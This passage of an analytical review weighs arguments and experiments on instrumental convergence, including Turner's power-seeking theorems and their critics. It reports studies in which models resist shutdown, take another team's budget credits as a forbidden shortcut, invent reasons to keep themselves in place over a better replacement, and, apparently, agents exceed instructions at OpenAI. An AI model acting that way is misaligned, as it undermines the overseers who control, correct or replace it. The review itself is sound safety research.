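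Thorstad doesn't dispute that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, or that some future ones probably will unless developers prevent it. But Thorstad does dispute the inference that models would resist shutdown when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. The tests used only one task, a maths task that involved no significant harm. Clearer instructions largely solved the problem, and most of the remaining resistance came from a single model, Grok 4.

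The point about Grok 4 is true only of runs in which models had instructions to allow shutdown. Without those instructions, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 did. Thorstad's point about harm is much stronger. A model that ignores an unclear request to stop doing maths might still stop if people's lives depended on it.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming, notes that researchers use refusal to shut down as one proxy for power-seeking. In this case the proxy is loose, because a model that carries on with its maths problems keeps itself running a little longer but gains no resources or lasting control over people.

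### Making the shortcut useless

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed a test that varies whether breaking a rule would help. They gave ten models seven tasks in simulated workplace computer systems. In one, the model had to keep a cloud service running when its budget was too small. The approved route was to scale the service down and request more money, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team. Each task came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent.

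Each version had 210 runs, and five of the versions are especially informative:

| Version | Runs in which a model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route works | 4 |
| Same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |

The fall from 17 to 1 is good evidence that usefulness affects what models do, because the models had permission in both versions. Imitation alone doesn't explain the fall well, and it doesn't explain why raising the stakes made no difference, since higher stakes make a more dramatic story.

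The models also seem to have taken shortcuts mainly when they were stuck. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed that in 83 of the 86 cases, the model had used the shortcut to get its task done. In 74 of those 83, it had tried the approved route first. Either reasoning or a habit of finishing tasks could explain this pattern.

But the shortcut was equally useful to all ten models, and they behaved very differently. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. In one version of the cloud task, GLM-5.1 covered a shortfall of 500 credits by taking them from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. This fits Gallow and Thorstad's point that an agent may not pursue something that would be useful to it. Even with the approved route blocked, models didn't take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs,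 although some may have lacked the skill to do so.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues write that the behaviour doesn't by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. They tested whether a means was useful for the task at hand, not for a wide range of goals. Their seven tasks are a small sample of goals, and 73 of the 86 cases came from just three of them.

### Does reinforcement learning make models more instrumental?

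If rewards for success teach models to pursue instrumental goals, we might expect more of this training to make the behaviour more common. Yufei He and colleagues raised this question in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) and wrote 76 test questions to study it. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson put those questions to 16 copies of the model OLMo-3 7B, which its developers had saved at successive points in training and released.

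The model first learned from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths and coding. GPT-4o judged whether each of the trained model's replies showed instrumental behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving people.

After training on the example answers, 19 of the 76 replies did. The number rose to 29 after training on the pairs of answers, peaked at 35 early in the reinforcement learning, and fell to 9 by the end. For a larger model from the same family, it fell from 27 after the first stage to 17 after the last, though Alparslan and colleagues didn't test the versions in between.

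So more reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to more instrumental answers. This isn't very surprising for training on maths and code, because acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown doesn't help a model solve an equation. Training an agent to run a business for a month might have a different effect, but the study doesn't test that.

The scores also depend on which model judges the answers. A second model's verdicts matched GPT-4o's only 69 per cent of the time on average, and 55 per cent at the peak. Some questions are worded in a way that almost prompts a bad answer, such as one about how the AI would handle climate sceptics at a conference, including any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". The test also has the same weakness as Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o, because it measures written answers. A model that gives fewer bad answers after training may have become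 less likely to act badly, or only less likely to write about it.

### Learning from stories about AI

The best evidence for imitation comes from changing models' training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models from scratch on similar collections of web text, varying the material about AI. They then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of imagined situations. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, was always one that would help with many possible goals.

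A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI reduced this to 31 per cent. Adding documents about AI systems behaving badly raised it to 51 per cent, while adding documents about them behaving well cut it to 9 per cent. The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

Many of those documents described situations like the ones in the questions, so Tice and colleagues also tested the models on questions with no matching documents. On these, the stories about bad AI made no difference, but the stories about good AI still reduced bad choices from 40 to 6 per cent. The benefit lasted through the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

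The bad actions were equally useful in all four cases, so usefulness can't explain the differences between the models. Training text about AI clearly affected their choices. But the models were choosing from a list, and imitation may affect a model less when it spends hours on a real task and can observe which actions work.

Imitation may also explain a result that seems to strongly support self-preservation. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed each model test scores for two AI systems, one in use and one that might replace it. They told the model that it was the system in use, and later showed it the same scores and told it that it was the replacement. They counted how often the model recommended keeping the old system when it had the first role and switching to the new one when it had the second. They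 didn't ask models directly whether they wanted to survive, because training might have taught them to deny it.

Of the 23 models tested on 1,000 pairs of scores, 13 contradicted themselves in this way more than 40 per cent of the time. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 78 per cent for a version of Grok 4. When models played the system in use, they often invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed in the other role.

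Migliarini and colleagues connect this to instrumental convergence, but the concept doesn't fit the result well. The replacement always had the better average score. An agent that cared only about getting the work done well would give the same advice in both roles, and it would recommend its own replacement if the improvement was worth the trouble of switching. A model that defends its position anyway isn't doing so as a means to that goal. It may be arguing for the side it was assigned.

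Extra reasoning also reduced the bias. Qwen3-30B contradicted itself 77 per cent of the time in its ordinary version and 33 per cent in a version trained to reason at length. If the bias came from working out that survival is useful, we would expect more reasoning to strengthen it. But models that reason more may also be better at noticing tests, which could also explain the drop. Telling the reasoning version that it was being evaluated cut its rate to 20 per cent, while telling the ordinary version made little difference.

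A low score doesn't always show good judgement either. In a version of the test with real products, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed at least half the time to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with worse scores.

### From tests to agents at work

Some evidence now comes from agents doing real work. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a new model after incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks and that training them to remember helped, but it gave this only as an example, not a full explanation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, sees "early forms of instrumental convergence" in such behaviour. Both could be right, because forgetting a rule explains why it didn't stop an agent, but not why the agent had a reason to break it.

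Uuk and colleagues rate the overall evidence for a loss of control over AI as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely a loss of control is. None of the 19 studies they reviewed gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. The models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, and AI has improved a lot since then. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically enough.

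That is a serious limit here, because Tarsney and Carlsmith think the case for convergence is strongest when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete power. Nobody can responsibly test this by giving an AI a real chance at such power, and an AI given a simulated one may realise that it isn't real.

The experiments support a weak claim, that some AI agents sometimes break rules or resist shutdown because doing so helps them finish a task. They can't confirm or refute a theorem about most rearrangements of a reward function, because a few dozen models from a handful of companies aren't a random sample of possible goals. They also don't test Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks at random among the goals that fit, and they are very far from showing Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent that takes 500 credits from another team to keep a service running has put its task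 ahead of a budget rule, which is little evidence about whether it would put a task ahead of humanity's control over its future.

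## What the authors wrote and what others said they proved

Critics of instrumental convergence quote Bostrom and Turner most often. Both hedged some claims and stated others without qualification, so showing that a claim goes too far doesn't show that either of them made it.

### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Carlsmith

Bostrom did make the inference that Gallow and Thorstad reject. In 2012 he wrote that certain means are useful for many goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The version in his 2014 book, which Gallow quotes, refers to "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents" but keeps the word "implying". He weakened the inference, but did not withdraw it, by allowing that some agents would not find it worth the effort to acquire more resources.

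Bostrom was much more guarded about catastrophe. According to Gallow's abstract, Bostrom contends that instrumental convergence is a reason to think existential catastrophe is "the default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. But Bostrom claimed to see only "the outlines of an argument" for fearing that outcome. Gallow acknowledges this in a footnote, and adds that Bostrom hedges most of his claims and never explicitly sets out a careful argument for the conclusion.

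Gallow finds that the biases of a random agent "at best weakly support" the catastrophic conclusion. This is closer to Bostrom's position than it sounds, because someone who sees only the outlines of an argument could accept that its support is weak so far.

The same footnote contrasts Bostrom with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI in anything like current circumstances, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called this "the obvious thing that would happen". If his claim rested only on instrumental convergence, Gallow's result would be a serious problem for it. But the claim refers to current circumstances, which include how people build AI today, and Gallow's model does not cover that.

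Carlsmith's argument also changes a little when a critic restates it. Thorstad takes six premises from Carlsmith, about the period up to 2070:

1. Building powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
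5. This will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it. Thorstad states them without those conditions, and says so in a footnote. The conditional version is easier to accept with some doubt. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, given the earlier ones, would put the chance of catastrophe by this route at about 26 per cent. Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence bear on the third and fourth premises. If they led this person to lower the fourth from 80 to 20 per cent, that chance would fall to about 7 per cent. The critique can therefore matter a great deal to someone who never thought catastrophe likely.

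### Turner's claims from 2019 to 2022

Turner made some very strong claims and withdrew several of them. Turner wrote the first version of the best-known paper alone, under a different title, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019). That version stated that power-seeking behaviour "is, in fact, instrumentally convergent". The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued in 2015 that "thinking does not imply subjugating", and others had suggested that cooperation would be convergent instead. Turner answered that "reasonable interpretations of our theorems" contradicted these sceptics.

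The theorems behind this language were narrower than the later ones. They covered only deterministic environments and assumed that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution.

Turner also claimed to have proved that optimal action is "likely proportional to the power it supplies the agent". The theorem compares routes by how much each contributes to a state's POWER. A route's contribution is the probability that it is the best route, multiplied by the average reward it brings when it is the best. So a route that is often best usually contributes a lot for that reason alone.

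One commenter worked out what the theorem does imply when rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If one set of routes contributes six times as much POWER as another, it is at least three times as likely to contain the best route. The result is true but not much use for prediction, because calculating the contributions requires already knowing how likely each route is to be best.

Turner conceded the point before the end of 2019 in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, where he called the result "a bit tautological" and added an example suggested by the researcher Rohin Shah. In that example, trade school leaves the most options open, like the waiting room that leads to a junction, because students can still go to college afterwards. But two-thirds of students do best to go straight to college.

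Turner wrote that the example "kills any hope" of a theorem that agents seek out whichever future states have the most power, and that the existing theorem "wasn't as suggestive as I thought". Turner still believed that power-seeking was usually the right prediction, and thought that failing to prove it in general would mostly mean being "a little less aggressive in the claims".

The title of Turner's blog post about the theorems also changed. It was originally "Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs" (Markov decision processes). By the time Turner posted the *2019 Review Rewrite* in December 2020, the title no longer contained "Provably" and instead included "Often Robustly Instrumental". Turner explained in the rewrite that the supposed relationship between power and optimal behaviour "just isn't true in general", and that the new text gave conditions under which it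 holds.

The rewritten post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, contains one of Turner's strongest claims, that avoiding shutdown is convergent "in any MDP representing a real-world task and containing a shutdown state". The word "any" is Turner's own, and the theorems don't support it. Turner explains in the same post that the theorems assume independent rewards for different states, and that realistic tasks won't have such rewards. The 2021 theorems dropped this assumption, but they need symmetries that many real tasks may lack.

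The post's best examples support a more modest claim. In one Tic-Tac-Toe position, one move continues the game and leaves five final boards within reach, while each of the other five moves ends the game at once. If all final boards are equally likely to be the agent's favourite and the agent is very patient, continuing is best half the time and each of the other moves is best 10 per cent of the time. Continuing is therefore five times as likely as any particular alternative, but the agent is just as likely to end the game immediately as to continue it.

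The title of the 2021 paper, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", mentions no conditions except that the policies are optimal, but the paper's conclusion is more careful. Turner and colleagues wrote there that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. Thorstad describes theorems of this kind as "aiming to formally prove that artificial agents will be power-seeking", which fits the 2019 version better. But the 2021 paper isn't always cautious either. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to generalise beyond optimal behaviour in finite models, and they suggested that seeking control would often involve resisting shutdown "and perhaps monopolizing resources".

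A reader warned Turner in an online discussion that the paper's title could still give the impression that it proved a core argument for existential risk. The reader thought nobody should cite the paper as a formal proof of one. Turner agreed, but replied that the warning had been useful a year earlier, when the paper was very different, and that the paper now contained more hedging than most comparable work.

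This was true of the text, but people can pass on a paper's title without its caveats. Another forum user said they often referred DeepMind researchers to the paper when explaining convergent instrumental goals. The user wrote that a formal paper from a major machine learning conference was a much better reference for that audience than Omohundro's essay. Because the paper's formality made it persuasive, it was important for readers to know exactly what it had proved.

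Turner also drew stronger conclusions outside the paper. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner cited the paper while arguing that maximising an objective is a bad way to design a powerful AI. Turner said that only "a very small set of objective functions" would lead such an AI to choose a non-catastrophic outcome. That may be true, but the theorems don't distinguish catastrophic outcomes from harmless ones. An agent that avoids shutdown in every arrangement of its rewards might still be harmless.

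The strongest claim is in the abstract of Turner's doctoral dissertation, from June 2022: "since most agent goals conflict with ours, the agent would very probably resist correction". Turner hedges by beginning the sentence with "My theorems suggest", but the theorems fall short of the claim in three ways. They don't compare an agent's goals with human ones, so the conflict is an extra premise. They cover shutdown and other losses of options, but correcting an agent could mean changing its goal and leaving it running. And they count arrangements of rewards, which doesn't give the probability that an agent somebody actually builds would resist correction.

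A critic who attacks that sentence is attacking Turner's own words. Later in 2022, Turner and Tadepalli opened their abstract more cautiously, saying that *if* capable agents generally have incentives to seek power, they will pose enormous risks.

### Why Turner turned against the theorems

In May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of the rewritten blog post, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner mainly objected that the post gives a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward does in training.

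The theorems describe an agent that gets as much reward as possible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, however, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust a network. When an action earns a high reward, the algorithm makes the network more likely to act that way in similar situations. This procedure doesn't require the network to want reward, or even to represent it. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin, so anyone who had predicted its behaviour by calculating the best possible behaviour for the developers' reward function would have been wrong.

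In comments published with the 2022 paper, Turner wrote that the 2021 paper makes this mistake "super strongly" and called studying optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment. Turner also reported adding disclaimers about reward to the 2021 paper. The caveats in that paper's conclusion are instead that agents often can't observe everything and that trained policies are rarely optimal.

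At this stage Turner still recommended the 2022 paper, which doesn't assume optimal behaviour, and thought it might apply to realistic agents. The May 2023 note also recommends it as more realistic about reward. Less than a year later, Turner had given up on both papers. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) named them and claimed to be "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" for having written them.

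That post, published on LessWrong in March 2024, began as a memo for a retreat. It mainly attacks the counting argument for scheming and quotes Belrose and Pope's reply at length. Turner also blamed Bostrom for spreading the idea that reinforcement learning typically creates "a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had concluded from this idea that reinforcement learning looked like an unpromising way to give an AI good goals. Turner pointed out that developers now rely on it for that purpose, and that GPT-4 as we know it wouldn't exist without it. Turner wrote that, because of the same idea, "I personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems".

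Turner's regret isn't evidence against the theorems, and Turner has never said that the proofs contain an error. Of the two reasons Turner gives, the mistake about reward is fairly easy to repair, because the mathematics works for any assignment of numbers to states. We can read the numbers as the goals an agent has ended up with, whatever the developers rewarded. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem takes a step in this direction. That repair doesn't fix the second problem, which is about counting, because we would still need to know how likely training is to produce each set of goals.

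Turner's change of mind was also narrower than the title of the 2024 post suggests. In the post, Turner explicitly does not argue that alignment is easy, and excludes AI that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. Turner remained worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects, about governments misusing AI, and about competitive pressure to hand over economic decisions. A commenter asked about training an AI for a very long time, on tasks that reward results, until it learned to pursue goals in all kinds of situations. Turner agreed that this could be "a very bad idea", because training for agency might well produce agency, but did not think it was obvious that doom would follow by default.

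That exception has become more important since 2024, because companies now train and sell models to work as agents on long tasks. Turner's post is a strong argument against the claim that a text predictor with light further training will start scheming on its own. It is much weaker evidence about the systems Carlsmith has in mind, which make plans and pursue results over long periods.

### How other people retold the results

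Retellings can make a claim stronger, weaker, or stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Thorstad quotes a definition that Richard Ngo and Adam Bales attribute to Bostrom, on which goals such as survival are useful "for achieving almost any final goal". That is stronger than Bostrom's own phrase, "a wide range of final goals". A means that helped with 400 goals out of 1,000 would help with a wide range of them, but not almost all. The definition also leaves out Bostrom's claim that agents are likely to pursue these means, which makes it weaker in the respect that matters most to Gallow and Thorstad.

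Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, are more careful about where the danger is supposed to come from. They consider a large network that first learns to predict data and then learns from human feedback on many computer-based tasks. They argue that such a system could learn misaligned goals that are broad in scope, and that it would then be likely to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In a section on "pre-formal conjectures", they urge caution about anything that researchers haven't yet clearly observed or formalised.

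This is a stronger claim about real systems than the theorems make, but a weaker one about goals in general. It concerns goals that training might produce, so it doesn't depend on treating every arrangement of rewards alike. The word "likely" still relies on inferring that an agent will pursue something because it is useful, which Gallow questions. That inference is easier to defend here, because an agent with broad goals has more use for resources than one that wants a quart of milk. But the paper has to show that training will produce such goals, and most of it is about that.

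A 2023 exchange about a summary written for AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, shows how easily a reader can misunderstand what the theorems prove. A commenter objected that they don't prove an agent will probably seek power, only that an agent picked from the whole collection of possible reward functions, with each rearrangement counted equally, will tend to. The summary's author, Elstner, at first rejected this and pointed to proofs in the appendix of the 2022 paper.

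The two then found they were using the word "agent" differently. The commenter took an agent to have a fixed reward function, so that changing the function meant training another agent, while Elstner treated the reward function as an input that could change. Elstner accepted the objection for Turner's own work but noted that Krakovna and Kramar offer some support for a claim about individual trained agents. The commenter agreed to add a short caveat to the summary. The commenter's version was the accurate one, because "most" in the theorems refers to rearrangements.

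A review of Turner's first blog post is less accurate. The reviewer praised the post for proving that instrumental convergence is "in fact highly probable under a wide range of conditions". "Highly probable" is right for some of the post's examples, such as avoiding a single shutdown state when a patient agent could settle in many other states, but not for the Tic-Tac-Toe position, where continuing the game is best only half the time. "A wide range of conditions" is the reviewer's opinion, because nobody had proved how common the required environments are.

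But the overstatement came largely from Turner, who had put "Provably" in the original title and "any MDP representing a real-world task" in the rewritten text. The review also criticised the model for having so little structure.

### Amodei's essay and a reply

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes misaligned power-seeking as the intellectual basis for predictions that AI "will inevitably destroy humanity". He thinks the people who make these predictions mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for "definitive proof". He adds that people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often a clean-sounding story turns out to be wrong.

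Amodei doesn't name anyone in this passage, and the writers discussed so far don't fit his description well. Bostrom saw the outlines of an argument, Carlsmith made each premise conditional on the last, and Turner and colleagues denied having a mathematical proof about superintelligent agents. Yudkowsky comes closest, with his remark about everyone on Earth dying, but even he called this the most likely result in something like current circumstances rather than inevitable.

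Amodei objects more specifically that the argument assumes AI models single-mindedly pursue one coherent, narrow goal. He says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more psychologically complex. This is a reasonable objection to the paperclip maximiser as a picture of today's models. It applies only partly to the theorems, which assume a single coherent reward function but don't require it to be narrow. A reward function can give a different value to each of a million states, so it can represent very complicated preferences. Complexity makes power-seeking less likely only if some of those preferences count against taking power, as Thorstad's concern for fairness and the rule of law counts against robbing a bank.

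One reader on LessWrong answered that instrumental convergence and the optimality of power-seeking are "facts that describe important facets of reality". The reader argued that they lead to precise and useful models in economics, biology, computer security and many kinds of conflict between people. If current AI doesn't behave this way, the reader said, it's because it isn't yet very powerful.

Whether this is a fact depends on what it means. If it means that seeking power is the best policy for most goals, the college example contradicts it, since most students there do best to take the less powerful option. It could also mean that some plans for taking power would produce more paperclips. Another reader quoted Yudkowsky making the same point, that the danger lies in the plans themselves, whatever method an AI uses to find them. This reading is more plausible, but it is only about plans,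 and an AI would still have to look for such a plan, find it and choose to carry it out.

A third reader defended Amodei on this ground with the example of an AI that writes software. The AI might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a program. But if training has shaped it to think about code when someone asks for code, it may never act on that understanding, just as a person can find an argument sound and remain unmoved by it. The reader admitted that people also work out what would achieve a goal and act on it, as they had to do to reach the Moon. The reader wouldn't risk building a very powerful AI by relying on this defence.

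The first reader had a better argument than the appeal to facts. The reader claimed that an AI that doesn't tend to seek power won't be powerful enough for what people want to do with it, and that if someone did build one that was, somebody else could build a stronger AI without the same restraint. The reader allowed that current training methods might not produce such an AI by default for a while, but said this wouldn't change the argument. The argument may be right, but it depends on how developers compete and what difficult tasks require. It needs separate evidence because the theorems address neither.

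Amodei offers what he calls a more moderate and more robust version of the case for worrying about power-seeking. His complaint about "definitive proof" applies more to the reader's appeal to facts than to the published arguments.

### Which sentence each critique attacks

The table matches the main critiques with the sentences they dispute. A "gloss" is what a theorem's authors said it meant. No critic in the table found a false step in a proof.

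| Critique | Claim under attack | Who made it | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallow and Thorstad: agents don't always pursue what would be useful | Convergent means are "likely to be pursued" | Bostrom, 2012 and 2014 | Argument for catastrophe |
| Sharadin: extreme resources needn't promote a goal better than moderate ones | Convergent means "increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" | Bostrom, 2012 and 2014 | Argument for catastrophe |
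| Southan, Ward and Semler: rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal | Keeping one's goals is a convergent means | Omohundro and Bostrom | Argument for catastrophe |
| Gallow: having an incentive can mean two things | An AI "will be incentivised" to gain power, so it will seek it | Nobody named; informal discussions | Retelling |
| Readers in online forums: the symmetry conditions are hard to meet | "one should expect optimal policies to seek power in these environments" | Turner and colleagues, 2021 abstract | Authors' gloss |
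| Thorstad: avoiding shutdown isn't disempowering humanity | Optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at others' expense | Turner and colleagues, 2021, as a conjecture | Authors' gloss |
| Thorstad: rearranged values don't motivate an agent | Very patient optimal agents "tend to avoid getting shut down" | Turner and colleagues, 2021 | Authors' gloss |
| Thorstad: slight misalignment isn't enough | Some misaligned systems "will seek power over humans in high-impact ways" | Carlsmith, if the earlier premises hold | Argument for catastrophe |
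| Belrose and Pope: counting possible goals doesn't predict training | We should expect training to select a schemer | Carlsmith, "other things equal" | Argument for catastrophe |
| Turner: trained systems needn't seek reward | Reinforcement learning typically creates "a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal" | Bostrom, 2014 | Argument for catastrophe |
| Amodei: an argument about incentives isn't proof | AI "will inevitably destroy humanity" | Nobody named | Retelling |

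## Errors and overstatements in the critiques

Gallow and Thorstad both complain that people claim more for instrumental convergence than anyone has shown. Their own papers contain mistakes too. Most are slips that don't affect the argument, but a few affect the papers' conclusions.

### A citation to the wrong Turner

In the 2026 paper, Thorstad writes that the model of Turner and colleagues inspired several follow-up theorems, and twice lists "Turner and Schneider 2020" among them. The reference list gives this as a handbook chapter by Cody Turner and Susan Schneider, "Could you merge with AI?", on the singularity and radical brain enhancement. Alexander Turner, who worked on the theorems, is a different person. Thorstad's November 2024 working paper lists only two follow-ups, one by Krakovna and Kramar and one by Turner and Tadepalli, and doesn't mention Schneider, so the error came in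 during revision.

The argument does not depend on the chapter, but the citation makes it look as though there are three follow-ups when there are two.

Thorstad's definition of "most" also contains a slip in both versions. The formula requires *more* rearrangements to favour the first option than the second, but the sentence explaining it uses "at least as many", which is correct. The theorems would be false under the printed formula because, if every state has the same reward, no rearrangement favours either option and both counts are zero.

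Thorstad also writes as though the theorems counted only *involutions*, which are rearrangements that swap some pairs of states and leave the rest alone. The theorems use an involution to define when one set of options contains a copy of another, but they count every rearrangement. In Thorstad's eight-state world, shutdown keeps the agent's highest value in one in eight of all rearrangements, but in about 30 per cent of involutions (232 of 764). Thorstad's objection to counting rearranged values applies equally to either count.

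In the closing discussion, Thorstad claims to have shown in an earlier section that Turner's definition of power fits none of the three senses of disempowerment distinguished by the philosopher Adam Bales. That section no longer mentions Bales, apparently because the passage was cut. The 2024 version explains that people are *dominated* if AI has illegitimate power over them, *incapacitated* if they can no longer build a flourishing life, and *disenfranchised* if they lose their influence over decisions that shape civilisation. The comparison is slightly odd, because these senses describe what people lose, while POWER measures how well an agent could do. But Thorstad is right that a gain in POWER needn't involve any of these losses.

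Thorstad also simplifies the mathematics, as footnotes acknowledge. The simplified version leaves out policies that choose at random and a more general result about agents with unlimited patience. Leaving out the second is not unfair, even though Turner and colleagues rely on it when they discuss shutdown, because Thorstad accepts their inference there and the Dreamland objection also works against the fuller theorem. A large enough Dreamland contains copies of all the patterns that a patient agent could settle into in either room.

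### Did Turner and colleagues argue for catastrophe?

A more serious problem is Thorstad's account of what the theorems are meant to support. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is Thorstad's own formulation, and Turner and colleagues never state it. Thorstad begins the objections section by saying that they "argue not for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" but for claims about avoiding shutdown, yet describes their work in the closing discussion as "a leading formal argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit".

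The first description is more accurate, but it makes the charge of premise shifting seem odd. Authors shift a premise only if they set out to defend a different one. Turner and colleagues set out to show when optimal agents keep their options open, and their theorems address that question.

In the 2024 version, Thorstad went further and wrote that, on a natural reading, Turner and colleagues ask us to conclude that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity permanently, because there are so many ways to do it. Thorstad was right to remove this passage, because the theorems don't distinguish states by what happens to people in them and so can't show how many ways there are to disempower humanity.

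The best defence of Thorstad is that it doesn't matter who made the argument. Other people use the theorems to support predictions of catastrophe, and Turner has encouraged this in places, including with the conjecture about taking resources from other agents. Thorstad's 2024 version puts the complaint well, saying that the result runs into trouble "when pressed into service of the argument from power-seeking". The 2026 version promises to show only that the leading arguments "do not establish" Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which can be true whatever Turner and colleagues intended. The misattribution is unfair to them, but Thorstad's objection still applies to anyone who cites their theorems as evidence of a coming catastrophe.

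Thorstad is also a little unfair in listing Carlsmith among authors who think the argument rests on few substantive assumptions about AI agents. Carlsmith's report is about systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power. Those are substantial assumptions, and Thorstad's paper opens with six of Carlsmith's premises. The description is fair only in that none of these assumptions specifies a goal.

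### Papers that Thorstad didn't examine

Thorstad examines one set of theorems in detail and says that many of the objections "should generalize" to extensions of those theorems. Some do, including the objection that avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering humanity. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is also about avoiding shutdown, so it too leaves open whether an agent that avoids shutdown would disempower humanity.

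The objection about rearranged values doesn't apply as easily to Krakovna and Kramar's model, because it includes training and they rearrange only the rewards of states that training never reached. Suppose someone's upbringing included many chances to help or rob old ladies, and the person learned to help. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem would keep those values fixed, so Thorstad's example is no objection to it. A critic would have to attack their assumption that training picks at random among the goals consistent with it.

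The 2024 version discusses this later work more. In it, Thorstad quotes Turner and Tadepalli's speculation that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, so that most settings would produce agents that tend to seek power. He replies that this goes well beyond their formal results and needs a separate argument. The 2026 version omits both the quotation and the reply. It extends its verdict to the follow-ups while discussing them less, which is a weakness, although it hedges that extension with "should".

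Thorstad conceded too much in the earlier version by writing that some theorems "establish Goal Pursuit" for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Goal Pursuit is about what agents are *likely* to do, and Thorstad argues elsewhere in the same paper that counting rearrangements doesn't tell us that.

### From five objections to three

Thorstad raised five objections in 2024. The 2026 version has three, and the new objection, motivational inertness, consists largely of material from two of the old ones.

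| Objection in 2024 | What became of it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Premise shifting | Kept |
| Wise fool problem | Dropped |
| Designer neutrality | Dropped by name; the point that agents don't act on rearranged values moved to motivational inertness |
| Threat durability | Kept, with Dreamland as its example |
| Amorality | Dropped by name; the example of the old lady moved to motivational inertness |

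Thorstad also cut the whole discussion of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, which is available on request according to a footnote, and added the reply to the argument from misalignment. The reply makes the paper more useful because many people who expect a catastrophe have never relied on the theorems.

Thorstad strengthened his case against Turner and colleagues by dropping the wise fool problem. This was the objection that their result belongs to a reinforcement learning framework and might not apply to an agent that thinks about shutdown in more sophisticated ways. But a Markov decision process describes the choices an agent faces and their consequences. It doesn't describe how the agent thinks, just as the rules of chess don't describe how a player chooses a move. A policy that earns the most reward is optimal whether the agent found it by trial and error or by careful reflection. The theorems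 fail to cover a thoughtful agent only if it cares about something that rewards for states can't represent, such as whether it broke a promise to reach its current state.

### Does an exception make the thesis false?

Gallow's boldest claim, near the end of *Instrumental Divergence*, is that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false", though Gallow allows that it contains some truth. Gallow's reason is that, for most of the means on Bostrom's list, "there are decisions in which" an agent with random desires is no more likely to pursue them than not.

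Bostrom claimed that means such as resources and technology would help in "a wide range of situations", which allows for exceptions, so a single situation where they don't help doesn't refute the claim. Gallow leaves this phrase out when stating the thesis, saying only that it will likely be rational for a superintelligence to pursue resources, technology and so on.

Gallow accepts one item on the list, the bias towards keeping desires, even though it has exceptions. In Gallow's two-button example, an agent has to change its desires in order to satisfy them, yet Gallow still says the bias holds "in a great many decisions". Exceptions alone shouldn't be enough to reject the other items either.

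Gallow couldn't have shown that the exceptions outnumber the other cases, because the model assigns no probabilities to decisions. Gallow gives the missing probabilities as the reason for not making a stronger claim about keeping desires, and should have applied the same caution to "mostly false" a few paragraphs later.

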